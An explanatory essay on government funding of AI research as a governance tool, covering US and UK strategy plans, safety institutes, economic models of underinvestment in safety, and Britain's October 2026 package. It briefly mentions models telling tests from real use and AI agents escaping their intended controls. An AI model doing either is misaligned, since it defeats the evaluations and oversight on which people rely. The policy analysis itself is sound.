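# Public funding of AI research as a tool of AI governance

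## What public AI research funding is and how it can govern

Public funding of AI research is government spending on the study of artificial intelligence. It pays for university grants, government scientists, computers for researchers, and sometimes a finished result. The United States spends billions of dollars a year on it. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report from the body that coordinates research across US agencies, lists a request of $2.8 billion for fiscal year 2026. Most of this money has the usual aims of science spending, such as growth and defence. But a government can also use it for AI governance, which means trying to influence how people build and use AI and how much harm results.

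Rules are the more familiar form of AI governance. A rule forbids or requires something, usually with a penalty for breaking it, and it binds companies that would rather not comply. A research grant can bind only those who apply for it, but it can change which questions researchers work on, who those researchers are, and who is able to judge the results.

Suppose a company reports that its new frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models of its time) cannot help anyone make a chemical weapon. A law could require the company to test for this. Public money could pay for a better test, or employ chemists with security clearance to repeat the company's test. The company could still release the model, but others could check its claim. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) objected to the lack of such checks. It said that most tests of the most advanced systems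 took place inside the companies that built them, and that outsiders could not verify the results.

Funding research can also shorten the time governments spend waiting for evidence before they legislate. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

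A government can steer a field through research funding without regulating anyone. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported on a memo in which the White House budget and science directors told agencies to put AI and quantum computing at the top of their research priorities for fiscal year 2027. The memo didn't require companies to do anything, but it gave researchers who depend on federal grants a reason to take those priorities into account.

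### The instruments

Open grants are the loosest instrument. A funder names a broad field, researchers propose projects, and reviewers choose among them. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) works this way, and its *Super Intelligence* page describes the agency's mission as funding proposals from scientists, engineers and educators across the country. (The title reflects only a change of label. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in federal use.) Open grants bring in ideas that officials would not have thought of, but they give the funder little control over where the field goes.

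In a directed programme, one person sets a goal, picks teams to pursue it and can drop the ones that fall behind. The programme's success depends heavily on whether that person chose a good goal. DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, is the model for such programmes. Its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, paid several teams to build systems whose decisions a human user could understand.

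A government can also hire researchers itself. Public institutes with their own staff, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, give the state in-house technical experts who can test AI models and judge companies' claims. Grants to universities don't provide this, at least not at short notice.

Public computing is computing power that a government owns or pays for and gives researchers to use. The UK announced Isambard AI, a supercomputer for AI research, in September 2023. The American version is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which depends partly on companies. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of federal AI policy by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, reports that NAIRR has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with resources from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. Some of the researchers who might check on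 technology companies therefore use machines, models or software that technology companies lend them.

Governments can pay for results instead of effort through prizes and advance purchase commitments. With a prize, the government announces a target and rewards whoever reaches it, so the entrants bear much of the cost of failure. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, gave $4 million to the team whose system did best at finding and repairing software flaws without human help. With an advance purchase commitment, the government promises to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets a stated standard. In the best-known case, five governments and the Gates Foundation put up $1.5 billion in 2009 to buy pneumococcal vaccines suited to poor countries.

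The standard for a similar purchase commitment on AI safety would be hard to set. Trials can show whether a vaccine protects children, but nobody has an equally good test for whether a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that such testing has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A purchase commitment for something narrower, such as a tamper-resistant chip, looks easier to write.

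Conditional funding comes closest to regulation. The government gives money or computing power only to recipients who accept stated rules. The Wilson Center describes one such condition on US life sciences grants. Under a 2024 framework, recipients must get synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that attest to screening and record-keeping. The condition doesn't apply to laboratories without federal money, and a similar one for AI wouldn't apply to a company that relies on private investment. Funding can also be used to discourage regulation. A December 2025 executive order put pressure on states that regulate AI by linking federal grant policy to a review of state AI laws that the administration may challenge.

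Several of these instruments build long-term AI capacity if a government keeps funding them. This capacity consists of the researchers, institutes, computing power and data that let a country do or evaluate AI research for years. Prizes and purchase commitments contribute less because the money stops when somebody wins or delivers.

### Safety, security and capability research

Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment, the work of making systems act as their designers or users intend. Security research aims to protect AI systems from attack or theft, and to defend society against attacks that people carry out using AI. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more.

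Officials do not use "safety" and "security" consistently. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) uses "safety" for work that keeps an AI system from causing new harm, and "security" for monitoring that the system itself stays intact. British ministers mostly use "AI security" to refer to weapons, cyberattacks and crime, much of which would count as harm under the American plan.

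A larger problem is that one piece of work can belong to all three categories. DARPA's challenge, for example, was about finding software flaws automatically. This is security research, because a hospital that finds a flaw in its software before a criminal does can fix it, though the criminal could use the same tool to find the same flaw. It is also capability research by any sensible definition, because a model gets better at the task largely by getting better at reading code and reasoning through long problems. If the project also taught researchers how to check that AI-written repairs do what their users wanted, someone could fairly call part of it safety research too.

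Even measuring a model's hacking ability has two uses. The British and American institutes published a preliminary joint assessment of how well Kimi K3, a Chinese model, performs at cyber tasks. Governments need that information to prepare defences, but a developer can also use a good test to train a model to hack better. A grant's label therefore shows little about how the research will be used, and it helps to ask who gets the tool first, whether the researchers publish it, and how much of the improvement carries over to other tasks.

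### When public money adds something

The standard argument for spending taxpayers' money on AI research, even though AI companies have their own, is that some research is a public good. Many people benefit from it whether or not they paid, so private funders pay for too little of it. For example, a company that develops a reliable way to detect deception in AI models bears the whole cost, but once it publishes the method, its rivals can use it almost for free.

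The gain to the rivals and the public is a spillover, a benefit or harm of research that falls on people other than those who paid for it. Harmful spillovers matter here too, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a more useful product and perhaps a more useful weapon. Capability spillover is the part of a safety result that also makes AI systems more capable.

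The test of whether a particular grant achieves anything is additionality, meaning the research that would not have happened without the grant. If a government funds ten projects and the laboratories would have done six of them anyway, the funding has added four. Crowding out is the related case in which public money replaces private money that someone would otherwise have spent. For example, if a state institute tests a company's model for free and the company cuts its own testing by the same amount, the total amount of testing does not change, although an independent tester may be worth funding for its own sake. Both additionality and crowding out are hard to measure because they depend on what would have happened without the grant.

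### Plans and institutes, 2016 to 2026

The US government has officially used the public-goods argument for a decade. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) assumed that industry would keep raising its AI spending but still neglect some important areas, and it told agencies to concentrate on those. Its seven strategies listed long-term investment in AI research (Strategy 1) separately from the safety and security of AI systems (Strategy 4).

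The first Trump administration kept the seven strategies and added an eighth, on partnerships with universities, companies and allies. In a letter introducing the White House's *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), the technology official Michael Kratsios wrote that the plan "does not define specific research agendas" but sets an expectation for the overall portfolio. The same is true of the other plans in the series, which rank priorities while Congress and the agencies decide who gets money.

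Congress then put the planning into law through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, in force since January 2021. The act authorised National AI Research Institutes and an annual report on federal AI research. It also required an update of the strategic plan, according to GovWin's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement*, an analysis for government contractors.

The Biden administration updated the National Science and Technology Council's plan in May 2023, adding a ninth strategy on international collaboration. The updated plan's safety chapter named existential risk from artificial general intelligence among the long-term risks that need more research. But the strategies overlap. Strategy 1 covers both improving AI's perception, learning and reasoning and measuring and managing the risks of generative AI, so an agency could follow it while spending all its money on improving capabilities.

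There seems to be no research plan newer than the one from 2023. In April 2025 the second Trump administration asked how to rewrite that plan to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader in AI". *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, collects 333 replies. In July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a new research plan. More than a year later, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House science office still had to produce an AI plan. The ten newest items on the office's news page in early December 2026, which go back to May, include no such plan.

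The closest thing is the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which puts AI and autonomy among three priorities for battlefield advantage, but it covers national security rather than AI research as a whole. Even so, the emphasis has shifted. All three plans had a strategy for "safety and security", while the National Science and Technology Council's May 2026 summary of federal AI research lists "AI security and resilience".

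Britain focused on hiring researchers, and in November 2023 it set up the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a smaller government taskforce. The institute's role was to test advanced models, do safety research that others neglect, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The UK government said the institute was not a regulator and would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. The institute also pays outside researchers through a grant fund called the Alignment Project.

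On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and closer ties with defence and intelligence. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". That is hard to reconcile with the announcement's statement that the institute would no longer focus on bias, since its founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the things to test. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start, and he may well be right about how the staff had spent their time.

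The American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, followed within four months. It was part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described the new body as industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quoted its brief as "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples.

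The testing continued after the name change. By August 2026 CAISI had published evaluations of several models, though the Wilson Center found no public record of how other agencies use the findings.

### Four views of what the money is for

Supporters of public AI research disagree about its purpose. Some think governments should fund safety research because markets undersupply it, much as governments fund basic medical science. Others argue that a country needs its own researchers, computing power and firms to have any say over AI, and that safety comes partly from that strength. A third group cares more about independent scrutiny of AI companies, and wants skilled researchers and testers whose salaries and computers do not come from the firms they examine. Critics of all three positions argue that research funding cannot replace rules, because knowing that a model is dangerous does not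 oblige anyone to hold it back.

Evidence can settle some of this. How large is public safety funding compared with what AI companies spend? Do grants bring new people into safety research, or do they pay existing researchers for work they would have done anyway? How much does safety research speed up capability? Do public researchers' findings change what companies do? Can a ten-year programme outlast several governments and produce results before the systems it studied are obsolete?

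## The case for paying for safety research that markets undersupply

AI companies do their own safety research, but supporters of public funding argue that they do less than the people exposed to the risk would choose. Supporters give three reasons: people outside the company bear much of the harm, rivals can copy the results, and a company that slows down to be careful may lose its market. Economists have begun to quantify this argument, and some of their estimates are very large.

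### Why companies buy too little

A company has good reason to protect its customers, who can take their business elsewhere, but much less reason to protect everyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, whose victims may never have used the product. The incentive is even weaker when the harm is delayed, spread over many people, or hard to trace.

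Courts can make companies pay for harm they cause, but only up to what the companies own. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concluded that the largest frontier AI developers could pay a $20 billion claim, while many of the start-ups might not be able to. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, was surprised to find that the race for market share and the ease of copying research seemed to matter at least as much as this limit on what companies can pay.

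Copying matters most for exploratory research. A company that refines an established method, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, gets a better product fairly soon. But a company looking for a new kind of AI system whose safety could be proved mathematically pays a lot up front for something that may never work, and that rivals can copy if it does. Trout strongly suspects that companies undersupply exploratory research, and calls public grants essential for correcting the shortfall.

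Competition does lead companies to invest in some safety. A chatbot that makes up facts annoys its users, so a company that fixes the problem gains an edge over its rivals. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a similar case, in which one company supplies a model to several competing firms. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. Each agency can pay for extra training to reduce these errors. Fewer errors lower its costs, which helps it take business from the other agencies, so the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profits.

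The AI model's supplier, by contrast, gets only part of the gain from its safety training, because the training helps every agency but the supplier has to bargain with each of them over fees. It may therefore spend too little even to maximize the industry's profits. So frontier developers can underinvest even in preventing everyday errors, the only kind Tsoy's model covers.

Catastrophes are harder for markets to deal with because they are rare and uncertain, so a company that lowers the chance of one has little to show its customers. Trout's evidence that companies neglect them consists of press reports about rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband its team on controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence isn't strong. Disbanding a team doesn't show that total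 safety spending fell, and the respondents may not have considered what to cut to make room for more safety research. It is more telling that fewer respondents chose "much more" when the question listed everyday problems, such as biased decisions, among its examples. That suggests they saw the shortfall mainly in work on catastrophic risks.

### Why companies race

Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones imagined a company reasoning that its restraint would change nothing, and that it might as well keep racing because it could be safer than the others.

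In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to split this motive into parts. The model has three companies and covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research. A company that gets ahead is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company wipes out all three.

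Gan then asks how much a month's delay must reduce risk before a company will accept it. Gan measures this by cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period (a cut of 1% means 0.01 off the total). If all three companies had to follow a common rule that maximised their joint value, they would accept any delay that cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.25% for each month of delay, because a 0.25% cut is just enough to make up for getting their profits later.

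A company deciding alone will accept a month's delay only if the delay cuts the danger by at least 8.3%. Of this, 0.25% covers the same loss from waiting. Another 0.5% arises because each company's research creates only a third of the danger. A company that slows down alone reduces only that third, so the delay has to do three times as much good before the company will accept it. The remaining 7.5% comes from competition for the prize. A month's delay lowers the company's chance of winning, a loss worth 2.5%, and this is tripled for the same reason.

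The company's threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of companies (3), r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning (0.075 a month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). The table shows what happens when Gan removes each motive.

| Case in Gan's model | Hazard cut demanded for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
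|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Each company counts all the danger it creates | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Being early doesn't help win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing companies get through the period in 18 months, while the common rule would extend it to 69. Companies race because they compete and because they don't count all the danger they create. These two motives multiply each other, so the share of the extra risk that comes from competition depends on which is removed first. If Gan removes competition first, 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule disappears. If the companies first start counting all the danger they create, competition accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average of the two estimates is 65%.

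These figures are uncertain because they depend on assumptions. Gan had no observations of how much companies care about being first, so he assumes that they spend half their computing power on capability research and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest's 7.5% is therefore the remainder not explained by the other motives. The 75% chance of catastrophe is also an assumption, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a 25% chance instead, the contest's average share drops to 44%.

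Public researchers might make safety research more productive by publishing methods that every company could use. In Gan's model, a 25% increase in productivity would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept their original pace. But the companies respond to the lower danger by speeding up, which cancels about a quarter of the benefit and leaves the chance at 66%.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are somewhat more hopeful. They model two companies and a safety threshold that rises steadily, for instance as alignment research improves. The companies are in danger only when the most advanced AI is above that threshold. Under some conditions, the leading company races to a certain distance above the threshold and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up, without any government telling it to. Faster safety progress makes this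 outcome more likely, presumably because the leader has less time to wait. But a race is still possible even when safety improves almost as fast as AI can. In both models, government funding for safety research should lower the risk but may not end the race.

### What a lower risk is worth

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US economic output per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 per person a year, or more than 5% of output.

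The 1% is cautious compared with the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which was 5% or 10% depending on the question. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that 4% wasn't necessarily the right amount.

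The calculation counts only people alive now. That makes it easier for governments to use than an argument from longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that one prominent longtermist argument would justify preventing catastrophe even if it required extreme sacrifices from the present generation, so democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to reduce catastrophic risks.

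But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole 1% risk, and money may remove only some of it. Jones therefore builds a model in which a typical person divides income y between consumption c and spending on safety x. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the value of the rest of life, and β discounts V because it comes later. The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much enjoyment today as it adds in expected future life. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

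s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, about 180 for an average American ($10 million divided by $56,000). Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum for η. With a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so the person should spend nearly 2% of income on safety.

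The full version of the model specifies how much spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP, roughly $31 trillion, would remove a quarter of it, lowering a 1% risk to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The next table shows how this result changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

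| Change from the baseline | Recommended spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9 |
| Money can remove up to 80% of the risk | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
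| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 |
| One future generation, as large as today's, also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random values for the main assumptions, including a risk anywhere between zero and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

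The simple calculation reveals a problem with the baseline in this March 2025 version. A year's GDP is about $85,000 a person. If spending it lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, the benefit is 0.25% of $10 million, or $25,000, which is less than a third of the cost. Yet the best amount to spend in the model is more than a year and a half's GDP over the decade. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The equations include ten years of spending in the reduction in risk but only one year of lost consumption in the cost. If they included all ten years in the cost, the best amount would be zero at a 1% risk and about 8% of GDP a year at a 5% risk.

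The most important assumption is how much risk a given sum removes. In the table, counting a future generation raises the justified spending most, but weak effectiveness can reduce it to zero. Even without the correction, Jones finds that spending a fifth as effective as the baseline would not be worth starting. Spending would also not be worth starting if the initial risk were low enough, but there are surveys about the risk, and agencies have an established figure for the value of a life. Nobody has comparable evidence on what safety spending achieves. In slides from August 2025, Jones called the simple calculation "incomplete so far" because it leaves out how effective mitigation is.

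The same slides give a lower figure of a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, which Jones considers straightforward to justify. Over ten years it would cost about $2,800 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.03 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.97%. Whether it would do so is still a guess, but this figure is easier to defend than the larger one because it requires a much smaller reduction in risk.

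*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) also finds "alarming underinvestment" in safety and alignment research, using a different model that compares scenarios from abundance to extinction. A planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to avoid even a small chance of extinction, and might prefer not to build the most powerful AI at all if the risk could not fall to zero. That preference could reverse if people's satisfaction kept growing without limit as they got richer, because a good enough future could then outweigh the risk of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a lot for safety. Like Jones's simple calculation, though, the model shows what a lower risk is worth, but not how much research it would take to achieve it.

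Jones ends the paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips on which companies train and run AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. The reasoning is that AI companies impose huge costs on others, so the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. The tax would make racing more expensive and fund research that racing companies neglect. Jones leaves the question open. A simple tax would also raise costs for hospitals, universities and safety researchers who need the same chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers the related question of whether the computing power for extra safety work should come from customers or from capability research.

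### A third of research budgets

The best-known proposal for how much to spend is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The paper contrasted this target, which does not come from an economic model, with an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. *Time* covered the first version, backed by 24 experts, and *Science* published the final one in May 2024.

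The proposal to spend a third of AI research funding on safety rests on a judgement that making AI safe deserves about as much effort as making it powerful. It describes the share as comparable to what funders spend on AI capabilities, but doesn't otherwise derive the figure. A third of the US federal request for AI research in fiscal year 2026 would be a little over $900 million.

Bengio and colleagues argue for such a large share because they think making AI more capable won't by itself solve safety problems. Companies can improve a model's abilities by training a bigger one with more computing power, but in the researchers' view this won't solve problems such as supervising a system that can produce false but convincing answers, predicting how it will behave in unfamiliar situations, understanding what happens inside it, or testing it for dangerous abilities. Tests can sometimes show that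 a model has such an ability, but they can't reliably show that it lacks one, so anyone relying on them needs a wide margin of safety.

A weakness of a fixed share is that an agency could meet it without adding any safety research. The list of eligible research is broad and includes reducing bias, assessing risks to society and defending against AI-assisted influence campaigns. Much of this is worth funding, but an agency could get a long way towards a third by relabelling existing projects. It could also meet the target by cutting other AI research, such as work on medical uses. A target for new spending on named problems would be harder to game, though it would need updating more often.

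### Safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, extends the public-good argument from companies to governments. Each government has a reason to wait for another to fund safety research, because its own country will benefit anyway. Rivalry makes this worse, because a government that pays for safety may fear that its competitor is spending on offensive AI or economic advantage instead.

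The harm this does depends on the type of research. For a breakthrough, such as a way to prove mathematically that a system will behave as intended, one successful team may be enough, and a single rich country could pay for it. Common standards for safety assessment need contributions from many countries. Monitoring is only as effective as it is in the weakest country, since unsafe development anywhere can endanger everyone. Blomquist and colleagues compare this with disease surveillance, where an outbreak that one country misses can spread to the rest.

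The economist Mancur Olson used the term "privileged group" for actors who gain so much from a public good that they will provide it alone. The United States may be in this position for breakthrough research. Jones's simple calculation counts only American incomes and the value of American lives, so if the spending is effective enough, it is worthwhile for the United States even when no other country contributes. A smaller country such as Canada has a weaker case for acting alone, because a breakthrough costs about the same wherever it happens but would protect far fewer of its own citizens.

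Describing safety this way has drawbacks. If safety is treated as the whole world's responsibility, the few companies and states that build frontier models may find it easier to avoid their own. Companies may also do less safety research if they expect to have to give away the results. Some safety results also improve capabilities, which makes governments reluctant to share them with rivals. Some developers describe capability work as safety work, a practice critics call "safety-washing". Poorer countries also worry that safety requirements will slow their access to AI's economic benefits.

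I think these are reasons to use the label carefully more than to reject the economic argument. A government can fund research for everyone's benefit and still hold companies responsible for the danger they create.

### Whether useful projects exist

Reducing the chance of catastrophe may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but there may not be enough good research projects to spend that much on.

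The comparison with Covid-19 hides this difficulty. Most of the 4% of GDP that Americans gave up in the pandemic was economic activity that stopped. Staying at home was a known way to reduce infections, and the country could give up almost any amount of income this way without new scientists or new ideas. The closest equivalent for AI is slowing development, which Jones's slides list as one possible strategy alongside safety research and a focus on narrower AI systems. The large estimates are for reducing the risk by any means, so they may support slowing development, and accepting the lost income, better than they support a huge grant programme.

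A programme on that scale would also be very hard to run. Gilson puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year, over a hundred times the federal request for all AI research. A field that tried to grow that fast would run out of capable researchers long before it could spend the money.

Safety research has many open questions. Trout notes that several branches of it are only a few years old, including methods for using AI systems that their developers don't trust, tests for dangerous capabilities, and the study of models' inner workings. But turning a question into a useful project requires a promising approach, staff, computing power and access to models, and the project may still fail. Bengio and colleagues say they do not know whether technical work can solve the fundamental problems in time. They argue only that more research may make progress because people have done comparatively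 little so far.

That argument is reasonable for the next few billion dollars. A government deciding on a $500 million programme doesn't need to know what spending a year's GDP would achieve, and Jones's assumption about such a large sum is little help in judging the first projects a funder would pick. If the field is neglected, those projects are likely to be among the best available. The objection is much stronger against a research budget of 1% of GDP than against one several times larger than today's.

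A funder can also limit the cost of being wrong. It can offer prizes, or start with small grants and expand the ones that produce results. Some of the money can go to training researchers and buying computers, so that the field can use more funding later. Building this capacity takes time, and it works only if the money brings in people who would otherwise have done something else.

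## The case for building national AI capability

Some supporters of public AI research worry less about what markets undersupply than about which countries can build AI systems, run them and find out what they can do. A country that buys all its AI from abroad has to accept the prices, access terms and safeguards that the sellers and their governments choose. Funding research is one way to escape that dependence, along with buying computers and investing in companies.

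Liz Kendall, then the UK's technology secretary, made the case for building national AI capability in an April 2026 speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank (reprinted in Caithness Business, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, 2026). She said that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from around 60% a year earlier. Some countries respond by trying to build everything themselves, from power supply to finished applications. Kendall rejected that approach for Britain, saying it would keep buying the best foreign technology but specialise in a few things that other countries cannot do without.

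### Dependence, defence and influence

Kendall argues that home-grown AI makes a country less dependent on foreign suppliers, helps it defend itself against attacks made with AI, and gives it more influence in setting rules. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others, and the three benefits require different kinds of spending.

A country that depends on foreign AI is exposed if the supplier raises its prices or withdraws its product, or if the supplier's government restricts exports. *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* (Koopman, 2026) reported a similar warning from industry. But an AI service has many parts, including chips, data centres, electricity and the model itself, and a country stays exposed through any part it lacks. A hospital that runs an American model on British chips is still vulnerable to the American company withdrawing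 the model. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, reduce this risk because nobody can easily take back a copy the hospital already has. Kendall noted that such models are following the frontier closely. If that continues, it strengthens the case for domestic computing power and weakens the case for a domestic model company.

The defence claim has more direct evidence. The Next Web's *UK puts £130m into AI cyber defence in a £600m+ AI package* (2026) reported that flaws known as PHP2Shell had just pushed government websites offline across Europe. According to the article, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the British public sector. Attackers with similar tools could have found them too. Defenders need good tools and people who know how to use them, but the tools don't have to be British.

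Kendall's best example of influence was the AI Security Institute. After Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could discover new software vulnerabilities, the institute tested the claim, and its analysis attracted attention around the world. Kendall said that many countries wanted to work with Britain as a result, and planned to publish best practice on evaluating models through the international network of such institutes that Britain chairs. Britain may also gain some influence by hosting foreign companies. The UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of Britain for its first permanent home outside the United States, and Anthropic's plan to expand to 800 employees there. All this suggests that expertise makes others more willing to listen to a country, but it is weaker evidence that the country can get them to accept a rule they dislike.

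### The British package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced a package that draws on all three claims. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) divided the measures into "AI Security" and "homegrown capability". The chancellor, John Healey, confirmed them in the Budget four days later and added others, taking the total above £700 million, according to City AM's *Budget 2026* (2026). The table sorts the measures by what the money mainly buys.

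| Measure | Amount | What it pays for | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | A new laboratory (£100m); disease surveillance and medical countermeasures (£65m) | Protection |
| AI Security Institute | £120m extra | Testing AI models, research and technical standards | Protection |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | AI tools that look for security flaws in critical infrastructure and the economy | Protection |
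| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Cyber defence by AI agents, including a £25m challenge fund for UK companies | Both |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Detecting and responding to AI systems that act outside their intended controls | Protection |
| Public-service cyber security | £24m | Better defences for hospitals, schools and councils | Protection |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60m extra | Investments in UK AI companies | Industrial growth |
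| Sovereign AI procurement scheme | £60m | Government contracts for new AI products | Industrial growth |
| Local AI partnerships | £30m | Support for local businesses and AI skills | Industrial growth |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | £18m | Training chip designers | Industrial growth |
| Research on AI and the economy | £23m over three years, plus £10m a year | The AI Economics Institute and work on how AI will change jobs | Neither |

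If the challenge fund counts as industrial growth, ministers put more than twice as much into protection (about £454 million) as into growth (about £193 million), even though much of their language was about British industry.

Most of the protection money, though, goes to defending society against disease and cyberattacks rather than making AI systems themselves safer. The AI Security Institute and the Agentic Security Unit come closest to safety research, and together they receive £160 million, less than a quarter of the total. The institute's share is still a large increase, equal to half of its settlement in the 2025 spending review, which Civil Service World's *Spending Review* put at £240 million.

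The largest item is the National AI Biosecurity Initiative, and most of its money will go to a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the lab as an independent non-profit that will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. On top of the government's £100 million, OpenAI will give £100 million in computing power and model credits (prepaid use of its AI models). Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, access to models and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that builds AI models for biology, will collaborate on research.

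The companies' contribution is worth less than £200 million in cash. The lab can't use credits to pay a virologist or buy a rival's model, and a company can supply its own product for less than the listed price. Access to the most capable models may be the more valuable part if the lab couldn't otherwise buy it. The Treasury presented the package as a way to reduce dependence on other countries, but the lab will rely on two American companies for much of its AI. This makes sense for defence because it gets the best available tools to British scientists quickly. However, it doesn't make Britain more independent, and the lab would need a fallback if either company changed its terms.

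The Next Web pointed out that the Treasury had not said when the new cyber tools would be in use or how far they would act without human oversight. Oversight matters here because the Cyber Shield will use AI agents to protect critical infrastructure, while the Agentic Security Unit exists to catch agents that escape their controls. Finding flaws helps only if somebody repairs them. City AM reported that ministers would consult in 2027 on who should be liable for security breaches, which might do more than a research centre to make software companies fix their products.

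The same Budget included a "British Data Centre Covenant", which Chapman (2026) described in *UK Budget 2026*. Operators get priority access to the electricity grid if they commit to supporting local communities, creating jobs and protecting water supplies. The government also wants sensitive data from public services and the armed forces to stay in Britain. Grid access is valuable enough that a government could ask for more in return, such as reports on large training runs or access for safety testers, but Chapman lists no such conditions.

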